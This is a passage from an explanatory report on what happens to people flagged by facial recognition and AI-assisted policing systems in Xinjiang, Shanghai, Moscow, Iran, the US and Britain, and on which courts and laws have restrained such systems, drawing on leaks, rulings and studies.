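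Buyers therefore probably shape how the systems are used more than sellers do, because they choose the targets and decide what happens to them. But sellers strongly affect how many people a government can target and how much skill it needs to do so. Refusing to sell can make a difference only if the buyer has no other source, and Pakistan found a new supplier the same year Sandvine left.

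## What happens to a person who is flagged

Whoever runs a surveillance system decides what an alert leads to. According to the Met's 2024–25 figures, London police stopped six people after false alerts and let them go within five minutes. In southern Xinjiang in June 2017, the authorities sent most of the people flagged by the IJOP policing platform to camps.

### One week in southern Xinjiang

The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in four prefectures. Journalists published the secret bulletin in 2019 as part of the China Cables leak. The platform had flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons", and officials reported what they had done about them.

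| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin's arithmetic is slightly off. Besides the 419 people unaccounted for, the prefectures' totals for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 too many. But their figures for the camps add up correctly to 15,683.

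Hotan prefecture sent 75 percent of the people flagged there to camps, while Kizilsu sent 28 percent. The two groups may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that local officials had a lot of influence over the outcome. Under the bulletin, officials were to choose a measure based on the number and seriousness of a person's tags, with allowances for some groups. A public official with no problems on file could write a guarantee through their employer, and a student could get off with "criticism and education".

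Many of the people officials couldn't detain had moved away, used someone else's phone or identity card, or died. The bulletin called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to keep looking.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). Adrian Zenz, a researcher who reviewed the documents, said they showed a plan to lock the "students" in for at least a year.

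### Reasons for detention in Aksu

A leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, analysed in Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), gives reasons for individual detentions, which the bulletin omits. The spreadsheet is probably genuine, because Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it and two of its nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on a public court blacklist.

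The IJOP flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. Officials detained other people for:

- studying the Quran without permission, in one case in the mid-1980s
- using Skype, a virtual private network or the file-sharing app Zapya
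- repeatedly switching off their phones
- travelling to Turkey, or just to Beijing or another part of Xinjiang
- not paying rent on a plot of land
- being "born after the 1980s" and untrustworthy

Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of the detentions. Only about a fifth of those detainees, roughly 40 people or 2 percent of the list, had allegedly downloaded or shared extremist material themselves. The authorities did not accuse any of these people of violence. Most of the others detained for terrorism or extremism were relatives of someone who had allegedly downloaded or shared such material.

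Human review could make the system either harsher or milder than its rules. A local official told Human Rights Watch that officers had begun by arresting people who spread terrorist videos. Then each area got a quota, and they started taking drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, tired officials asked leading questions so that they could clear people. "You didn't go anywhere?" they would ask a villager the system had lost track of, and a yes was enough to close the case.

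China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions, and the detainees had no lawyer or trial.

### Xinjiang since the camps

Officials had largely wound down the camps in Xinjiang by late 2019, according to *Life after prison?* (2026) by the Xinjiang Victims Database, which documents individual detainees. But in the campaign that began in 2017, courts had also sentenced around half a million people to prison terms averaging nearly ten years. Large numbers became due for release only from 2022. The project has documented 177 people who died while serving their sentences.

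Some prisoners went straight to a camp after completing their sentences. Rustem Dadihan finished his sentence on 28 February 2019, and police in Urumqi drove him from the detention centre to a camp.

Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) reports a similar figure from a centre at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. That estimate covers people in custody, while the database's half a million includes everyone sentenced since 2017, including some who have since been released. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands remain in prison and that mass surveillance continues.

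Nobody has established how many of the prison sentences began with an IJOP flag, but the 2017 bulletin instructed police to save data on suspects' behaviour and relationships and pass it to prosecutors and courts.

### Shanghai's 206 System

In an ordinary Chinese criminal case, police can hold a suspect for a limited time, and a prosecutor then decides whether to approve a formal arrest, which usually means custody until trial. Prosecutors in Shanghai use the 206 System, which iFlytek built and the city launched in 2019, to help make that decision. It also produces recommendations on bail and sentencing. According to Ryan and colleagues, it uses over 50 variables, including the severity of the alleged crime, any admission of guilt, and the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Some of these may help predict whether a suspect will abscond, but they also count against poor suspects.

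*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) uses data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases with AI assistance took 23 percent less time, and judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations made with it, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it. The system also seemed to reduce arbitrary detention. These comparisons may overstate the software's benefits if prosecutors used it more often in simple cases.

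Prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the recommended sentence once they had seen it. A newer model in Shanghai adds to that pressure, because a prosecutor who wants to drop a case after the model recommends prosecution must explain why and send a form to a superior for approval.

Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 System and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. The defendant may hear only the result. A prosecutor can say that the software predicts a sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Such plea deals now occur in 87 percent of criminal cases in China, according to Wu and Lin.

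A defendant who refuses the deal has almost no chance at trial. Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in 2024, a rate of 0.03 percent according to Caixin Global's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025). Prosecutors charged over 1.63 million people that year, according to Cao (2025), in *China boosts efforts to safeguard national security and economic development*. That is one acquittal for every 3,900 people charged, and a conviction rate of about 99.97 percent. Ryan and colleagues give the rate as 99.7 percent, but this looks like a slip, since they base it on the same 418 acquittals. Because acquittals are so rare, a suspect's best hope is that the prosecutor drops the case, and the software advises on that decision too.

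AI monitoring continues after conviction. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a psychologist could intervene.

### Stopped in the Moscow metro

Police began making preventive stops in the Moscow metro after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Reuters' *Facial recognition helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of U.S. tech* (2023) draws on interviews with 29 people police had stopped in metro stations. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them.

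Alexander Zharov, an activist with earlier penalties for protesting, was stopped on 9 May, 12 June and 22 August 2022, all national commemorations. He then left for Germany. Sergei Pinchuk, a courier, had stood alone outside the Kremlin with an anti-war sign. Officers later approached him seconds after he entered a station, and he said they had a device with about ten photographs of him, apparently from metro cameras. He said a detective at the police station shoved him against a wall and grabbed his neck.

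OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, knew of at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters by 2023. In 141 of them, or 24 percent, police detained the person as a precaution. These are only the cases that reached the group.

Police officers may not know why someone is on a watchlist. The journalist Pyotr Ivanov spent several hours in custody although he had no criminal record and had not joined any recent protest. According to the International Press Institute's *Russia*, the police knew only that the system had flagged him. His news outlet worked out that the watchlist photo came from its own post about his release from an earlier detention, when police had held him while he was covering an anti-war demonstration.

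Police have also used the cameras to find and detain men avoiding the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports of at least seven such detentions in about a month.

People charged by police get a court hearing, but it seldom helps them. In Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, about 90 percent of the appeals against 153 guilty outcomes failed. When judges ended a case or returned it to the police, they often cited procedural errors or a lack of evidence. A person whom police hold for an afternoon and release without charge misses the protest and has no conviction to appeal.

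The European Court of Human Rights (2023) ruled for a Moscow man whom police had identified with facial recognition after he demonstrated alone. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, which the court belongs to, and no longer accepted the court's judgments.

### Text messages and seized cars in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In April 2023 police began a campaign against women who left their hair uncovered in cars, using cameras and reports from officers. They texted the car's registered owner, who might be the woman, her husband or a taxi company. The first message was a warning. In later messages, police could order the owner to stop using the car for a set period, and they could also seize it.

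According to Amnesty International, a police spokesman said in June 2023, two months into the campaign, that police had sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to take a car off the road, seized 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 people to the courts as repeat offenders. Police seized about one car for every 500 warnings. Sending a text costs almost nothing, and the police don't need to find the driver or prove who was in the car. Women told Amnesty that they had to queue at police offices and pay towing and parking fees to get a seized car back.

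In March 2025, a UN fact-finding mission described a further method, which relies on people instead of cameras. Through an app called Nazer, police and approved members of the public could report an unveiled woman in a car by entering its number plate, the location and the time. The software then identified the car's owner and sent them a penalty notice by text. By the time of the mission's report, the app also covered taxis, ambulances and public transport.

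### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police mostly use retrospective searches, and under their policies a match is usually a lead that an officer must check. In the six cases below, drawn from court filings and press reports, that check failed. In each case, prosecutors dropped the charges or police withdrew the warrant.

| Person | How the mistake got past people | Time in custody |
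|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A security contractor who had only watched the video picked him from a set of photographs | 30 hours |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland, 2022 | A probation officer who had met him twice said it was him; his wife said it was not | 9 days |
| Randal Reid, Georgia, 2022 | The detective told the judge that a "credible source" had identified him and did not mention software | 6 days |
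| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The victim picked out her old mugshot; she was eight months pregnant and the woman on video was not | 11 hours |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | The victim picked his photograph, though he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described | Over 2 days |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | A detective in North Dakota thought her photographs resembled the suspect; bank records later showed she had been in Tennessee | Over 5 months |

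In several of these cases, witnesses also identified the wrong person. If police show a witness a lookalike from the search results, the witness may well choose that person because of the same resemblance. Officers treat the identification as a second piece of evidence, although it mostly repeats the first.

In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 and change its police rules. Police there may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They need other evidence that connects the person to the crime, such as a phone record placing them nearby. In January 2025, the Washington Post found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a match without any such evidence.

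The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests at the time, few compared with the number of searches American police run. But all six people in the table had an alibi or an obvious physical difference. An innocent person who can't show where they were eight months ago might plead guilty, and then nobody would count the case as a mistake. Police also often don't tell defendants that they used facial recognition.

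### Face scans by immigration officers

Immigration officers can act on a match within minutes. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said ICE had told his committee that it treated a match in its face-scanning phone app, Mobile Fortify, as a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. He said an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted the match.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported an officer's testimony about a woman whom officers had detained in a raid in Oregon. They scanned her face twice with a facial recognition app, which returned two different names, both wrong.

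An error at this point can keep someone in detention, even though the scan did not cause that stop. The government generally doesn't provide a lawyer to people in immigration proceedings who can't afford one, as it does for criminal defendants. Immigration judges also work for the Justice Department rather than the independent courts.

### Shoppers on the wrong list

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its American pharmacies between 2012 and 2020. According to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint, employees who got an alert followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The company did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to mention it.

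Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images. If it used a similar system again, it would have to tell people when it put them on a list and how to contest the listing. The settlement gave the affected customers no money, and the chain closed its last shops in 2025.

Better software would prevent only some wrongful bans. In Britain, Facewatch admitted in 2024 that its system had wrongly matched a teenager whom staff at a Home Bargains shop had searched and thrown out. In 2025 the company's system correctly recognised Danielle Horan, a Manchester businesswoman, but she was on its list because a shop had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll, which she had paid for. In early 2026 staff at a London branch of Sainsbury's received a correct alert but confronted the wrong man, Warren Rajah. He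 had to send Facewatch a photograph and a copy of his passport to confirm that he was not on the list.

A British customer can demand a copy of their data, which the company must normally supply within a month. They can also ask it to correct or delete the entry. If the company refuses either request, they can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, or go to court. Horan needed this process to find out what she had supposedly stolen. In much of the United States, a shopper has no general right to see a store's list and can do little more than complain to the company or a regulator. In both countries, a shop can turn away most customers without proving anything, so someone removed from the list may still be refused entry.

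### Consequences and appeals compared

| Case | Usual consequence | Speed | Notice to the person | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang, 2017 | Camp | Within a week for thousands | Police arrive; often no clear reason | None |
| 206 System, Shanghai | Advice on custody, charge and sentence | Minutes for the advice | Often only the recommended sentence | Trial, but not of the software |
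| Moscow metro | Hours in custody, sometimes a charge | Seconds to minutes | Officers may not know the reason | Courts, if there is a charge; about 90% of appeals failed |
| Iran, headscarf rules | Warning text; car seizure for some | Soon after the sighting | Text to the car's owner | Mainly the police themselves |
| US police search | Arrest, when checks fail | Days to over a year | Arrest; police may not mention the software | Criminal court, then a lawsuit |
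| US immigration scan | Release or detention | Minutes | The officer holds up a phone | Immigration court, often without a lawyer |
| London police van | Conversation; arrest if wanted | Minutes | Signs nearby and an officer's explanation | Complaint or lawsuit |
| Rite Aid, until 2020 | Search, removal or a call to the police | Minutes | None about the system | Complaint to the company or regulator |
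| Facewatch shops, Britain | Removal and a ban of up to a year | Minutes | Signs in the shop; staff at the door | Data request, regulator, then court |

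## What laws and courts have stopped

An appeal usually comes after the arrest and helps one person. A court can also order police to stop using a system, and a legislature can ban it in advance. Written rules are poor evidence that a system has been stopped, since China has some of the world's most detailed rules on facial recognition. Systems that operators had to switch off and data they had to delete are better evidence.

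### The Cardiff case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came near South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. He was not on a watchlist. By then the force was regularly using the cameras on crowds, and it scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments.

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) upheld three of his five complaints:

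- The rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, which left too much to individual officers.
- The force's data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the scans did not infringe the right to privacy.
- The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was, but public bodies have a duty to check.

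The judges rejected Bridges's argument on proportionality because they thought the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was minor. They declared the force's conduct unlawful but did not ban the technology, so South Wales Police could start using it again once it had better rules, and it did. The ruling required forces to write down whom they were looking for, but it did not keep their watchlists short. The South Wales lists held 400 to 800 people, while the Met's now hold about 18,000.

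### Shaun Thompson and his brother

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the Met's watchlist. His brother was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. According to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

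Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met. The Met conceded that parts of its policy were unclear, published a new one in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits the lawsuit with removing broad categories from the watchlists, such as "associates" of wanted people. That seems only partly right, because the Met had decided to review its policy two months before the claim, and officers can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if specific intelligence suggests they will be nearby.

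The Met made another change in July 2024, raising its match threshold from 0.6 to 0.64, which probably spared more people a wrongful stop. Between January and early September that year, its cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, about nine times the rate of the following twelve months. It is unclear whether the lawsuit contributed to the change.

The new policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

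- **Hotspots.** Police can look for wanted people where crime is high or rising fast, and for missing people in places where they are likely to be.
- **Protective security.** Police can use it to guard important infrastructure, or at a public event if intelligence suggests a threat to safety. They used it at Heathrow Airport in November 2025.
- **Specific intelligence.** Police can use it where they have information that a particular person on the list is likely to be.

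Thompson and Carlo argued that even these rules let officers put cameras almost wherever they liked. In April 2026 the court disagreed. It found that the policy limited officers' discretion enough for the use of cameras to depend on rules rather than on their will, because an officer has to apply in writing and a more senior officer has to weigh the effect on privacy and protest before approving a deployment.

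The claimants objected that the Metropolitan Police could use "operational experience" to designate a hotspot. The judges interpreted the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, not one officer's hunch.

The Met divides London into hexagons and treats those with crime rates in the top quarter for their local police command as hotspots, according to the legal blog Inforrm. It can place cameras in a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of one. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research hired by the claimants, calculated that these rules allowed cameras in 85 percent of the Met's territory, or 62 percent by a later method. The judges found both figures unhelpful because a rule can be clear even if it permits a lot.

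### What the court was not asked

The High Court's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), notes that the claimants did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate and brought no claim under the equality duty that had helped Bridges. Inforrm calls the lack of an equality claim a missed opportunity. The ruling therefore does not establish that about a thousand arrests a year justify scanning millions of people, or that the Met chooses its locations fairly.

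When the Metropolitan Police won a judicial review over its use of live facial recognition, the judges wrote that the merits of the technology were not their concern. Mark Rowley, who heads the force, drew a broader conclusion from the ruling. "The question is no longer whether we should use Live Facial Recognition," he said in the force's statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

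The court also did not decide whether the Met reuses its watchlists, as Garbett suspects, because the claimants had challenged the written policy and not how officers applied it. It did agree that chance could not easily explain why two lists with more than 10,000 names were exactly the same size.

The judges were not persuaded that live facial recognition had become significantly more intrusive since *Bridges*. Their reasoning on this point seems weak. They may be right about a single scan, but the Met now scans as many faces in about two months as South Wales Police scanned in two years.

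Local Government Lawyer reported on the day of the judgment that Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. There was no public sign of an appeal ruling by early December.

### Britain's planned law

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would propose one in a Police Reform Bill. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people might be in the area. A new watchdog would check that forces comply and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. Businesses would get a separate legal code.

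The power to seek an injunction would be new, and it would let a watchdog act on a pattern of mistakes that no single victim can see. At present, someone like Thompson has to find lawyers and spend two years in court.

The word "could" makes the rule about wanted people broad, because almost anyone wanted in London could be in Oxford Street on Saturday. In their *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026), Big Brother Watch and ten other organisations ask for much stricter limits. Officers would need reasonable grounds to believe that each person on the list will be at the location, and a judge or independent authority would have to approve every deployment. Police could look for a suspect only if that person was likely to get at least four years in prison. Nobody could write an individual justification for 18,000 names before each deployment, so these limits would end the Met's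 current way of working. The groups also want the limits in the Act itself, because ministers can change a code of practice more easily than an Act.

William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but says they lack detail. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how anyone will measure necessity and proportionality, whether the watchdog will have enough money, and how it will enforce the code for businesses. The last question is hard because different laws apply to shops and police. In *Two cameras two rules*, Page (2026) proposes a single set of rules for all live facial recognition in public places, whoever runs it. He expects little change for most shops, which already cite theft and safety to justify their cameras.

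Police are expanding their use of facial recognition before the promised law is in place. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Privacy International (2026) notes that in late November the force began a six-month trial that gives 100 officers facial recognition on their phones. Liberty (2026), which backed Bridges, welcomed the promise of a law but said the safeguards should have come before the cameras.

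### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act has banned live facial recognition by police in public places since 2 February 2025, with exceptions that can cover, for example, a search for a kidnapped girl at a railway station.

1. Their country must have passed a law that allows such searches. Without one, the ban is complete.
2. The search must serve one of three purposes: finding missing people or victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; or finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime.
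3. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
4. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search and limit its place, duration and targets. In an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data.
5. They must report the search to the national regulators, and they can't take legal action against anyone on the strength of a match alone.

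The 16 crimes include murder, rape and armed robbery but not ordinary theft, for which the Met can put people on a hotspot watchlist. Frankfurt's police, who began using live facial recognition around the main railway station in July 2025, need a judge's order and search for specific people. The Act therefore still allows some use of the technology, but a London-style deployment with thousands of names would be very hard to fit within it.

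The Act treats retrospective searches much more gently:

| | Live | Retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | People covered by the three purposes | Suspects and convicted people, for any crime |
| Approval | Judge or independent authority, in advance | Judge or administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest |
| Exception to approval | Emergencies, for up to 24 hours | First identification of a suspect from evidence of the crime |
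| Applies from | February 2025 | December 2027 |

The last exception covers what detectives mostly use these searches for, identifying a face on a security video. The rules for retrospective searches were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European data protection law still covers police databases. The Act leaves out systems used exclusively for national security, and its ban on live identification does not apply to shops.

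### A banned march in Budapest

Hungary tested the Act within weeks, when its parliament made it possible in March 2025 to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees faced fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Joining a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so using live facial recognition to identify them would clearly have been illegal.

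But Hungarian police generally send still pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. The government could call that a retrospective search, and the limits on those searches had not yet taken effect. Digital rights groups argued that the Act counts a search with only a short delay as live, so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. No court settled the question before the march, and the EU's penalties for breaking the ban did not apply until August 2025.

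On 28 June, between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched through Budapest, according to the organisers. The mayor had declared the march a city event, which he argued did not need police permission. The police announced in July that they would not fine the marchers, though prosecutors later charged the mayor. The size of the crowd and an opposition mayor seem to have protected the marchers more than the AI Act did, but they can't have protected anyone who stayed at home for fear of the cameras.

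In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview AI without permission. It also ordered the force to train its staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to notify the people whose pictures officers had uploaded.

### American cities and their neighbours

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition. The Supreme Court limited the tracking of phones in *Carpenter*, but it has not decided whether scanning a face in public counts as a search. States and cities have therefore made most of the rules. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police use of facial recognition. More than a dozen others followed, including Boston. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops and restaurants.

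A city's ban on facial recognition doesn't bind police in neighbouring towns, who can run searches for the city's officers. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the city's ban. Police in Austin, Texas, which adopted its ban in 2020, had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times. Both cities' laws also restricted getting results this way, but the newspaper found no officer who had been punished for it.

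Eighteen known searches in about four years is very few for two large cities. The bans probably prevented a lot of routine use, even if some searches done as favours went unrecorded. The favours matter more to the people the police searched for, who would have had trouble finding out.

In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga, who was accused of robbery, details of the facial recognition software that had led police to him, including its error rates. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams went further by changing the rules for later arrests across the city.

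### Why companies fear Illinois

Illinois has the most effective American law on biometric data, but it does not apply to the police. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company needs a person's written consent before it collects their fingerprints or a scan of their face. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the company broke the law deliberately or recklessly. They don't have to show they lost money. These sums, multiplied by millions of users, can threaten even a very large company.

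Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over software that suggested names for faces in users' photographs. In November 2021 it shut the feature down worldwide and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The company had other reasons, including pressure from regulators, but few privacy laws have contributed to a deletion on that scale.

In 2022, Clearview settled a case brought by the ACLU by agreeing never to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and not to give Illinois's state and local police access until 2027. In 2025, a federal judge approved a separate settlement for people whose faces are in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so these people are to share a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million by an earlier estimate. They therefore profit if Clearview does well, which it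 can do mainly by selling to the police. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected to the settlement, partly because it did not make Clearview change its practices.

European regulators relied on fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the EU, says European law does not apply to it, and appears to have paid little or nothing. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million and told it to delete British residents' data. One tribunal overturned the penalty, a higher one sided with the regulator, and the dispute reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). Clearview maintains that its software does not monitor people's behaviour and that the deletion order could put it out of business (Burt, 2026,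 *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

### China's rules for shops and zoos

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras that identify people in public places only if they are necessary for public security and have clear signs. Operators can't use the images for anything else without a person's separate consent. Under facial recognition rules that took effect in June 2025, businesses can't make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work, and nobody can install the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Anyone who stores face data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

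These rules can help people in disputes with companies. Even before the privacy law, a law lecturer, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started to require face scans from its annual pass holders. In 2020 a court awarded him 1,038 renminbi, about $160, and ordered the park to delete his facial data. The next year an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. Neither court struck down the park's entry policy, so other visitors gained little directly. In 2022 a court in Tianjin ordered the managers of a housing compound to delete a resident's face data and give him another way to enter.

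China's privacy law limits the police much less. It applies to state bodies and requires them to stay within their legal powers, but they can collect data without telling people if notice would interfere with their duties. If they break the law, the main remedy is an order from a higher office. Cameras in public places must serve "public security", which is the police's own job, and their ministry co-wrote the 2025 rules. Chinese citizens can sue government agencies, but courts do not accept such suits over criminal investigations.

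No citizen is known to have made the Chinese police switch off a facial recognition system or take a name off a watchlist. Censorship could hide a few small victories, but it is unlikely to hide a ruling that limited police cameras in a whole city, because the police would have to obey it in public.

China's privacy law still, for example, gives tenants a legal way to refuse a landlord's face scanner, which tenants in many American states lack. The Party has reason to restrain companies that leak or sell data, because fraud angers people and rich technology firms can become rivals, but it has no such reason to restrain its own police.

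### Buenos Aires and New Orleans

Defenders of police surveillance in democracies often say that elections and independent courts make it safe. The case of Buenos Aires supports their argument. In 2019 the Argentine capital began using live facial recognition to find fugitives on a national list of tens of thousands of people. That year police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery committed by someone with the same name. A digital rights group sued, and the judge obtained official records showing that the city had requested biometric data on millions of people, far more than were on the list.

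A judge suspended the city's facial recognition system in 2022, and a second judge ruled that the city had introduced it unconstitutionally. The city had already switched it off during the pandemic, when people wore masks. The rulings stopped the city from switching it back on without new safeguards.

In Russia, the activist Alyona Popova brought a similar complaint over facial recognition in Moscow in 2019 and lost, and the city later extended the system across the metro. Both countries had privacy laws and judges, but the Argentine judge could make Buenos Aires hand over its records and then rule against it.

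New Orleans had safeguards on police use of facial recognition, but they failed. A 2022 city council ordinance let police use the technology only to look for particular suspects in violent crimes. It required trained examiners at a state centre to check each match, and the police to report their searches to the council. Officers nevertheless acted on Project NOLA's live alerts and left the resulting arrests out of those reports. The cameras did not belong to the police, and for about two years nobody who could have enforced the ordinance stepped in, even though the city had a council, courts and a free press.

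## Measured effects on crime, protest and speech

Police tend to buy surveillance equipment where crime or unrest is already high, which makes its effects hard to measure. If a city with many protests buys facial recognition and still has more protests than its neighbours a year later, the software may have failed, or it may have prevented even more protests. To tell which, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it.

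### Using the weather to study protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchases in 344 prefectures, which are usually a city and its surroundings. The protests, demands and threats came from a database of events extracted from news articles.

Unrest led police and other security agencies to buy more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition software in the next quarter. Police departments that had bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the recruits got desk jobs.

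It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest, because restless places bought the most of it. The economists therefore used the weather, which police can't choose. If people in two cities are angry about the same thing on the same day, but a thunderstorm in one affects how many come out, the resulting difference in turnout has nothing to do with how restless each city usually is. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for combinations that predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Weather alone predicted little, presumably because people with nothing to protest about don't come out just because the afternoon is dry.

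The economists then found that favourable weather led to a smaller increase in unrest in places that already had a lot of police facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the software weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have added eight incidents would add about six. Software and cameras together reduced the effect by more than half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

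Software purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so a city that bought more might also have had better informers or a richer government. The economists tested several such explanations. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the result. The estimate is still imprecise. In the simplest analysis, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it meets it once the economists adjust for population.

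Censorship is another possible problem, because the database would show the same drop if police had kept protests out of the news instead of preventing them. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

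The contracts helped the suppliers too. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had developed about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49 percent. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to government data, which it can use to improve other products. Police spending after unrest can therefore help fund software that makes later unrest easier to control.

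### Cameras, software and people with armbands

The conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) supports the finding about cameras with different data. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily monitored spots, fewer protests took place within 200 metres of the cameras, though some protests may have moved a block or two away.

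A likely explanation is that cameras can lead people to protest nearby instead, while facial recognition lets police find the organisers beforehand. But the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also police protests more aggressively in other ways.

China still relies on people to prevent protests. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, interviewed neighbourhood agents. Many neighbourhoods give agents ten points each month and deduct one for failing to visit a person on the police's list, but two to five if residents' complaints turn into collective action. Guo found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where there were more agents, but not where there were more cameras. An agent can promise an angry resident that someone will deal with the problem, or threaten the resident, before anyone protests.

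### More detentions and slower growth in welfare

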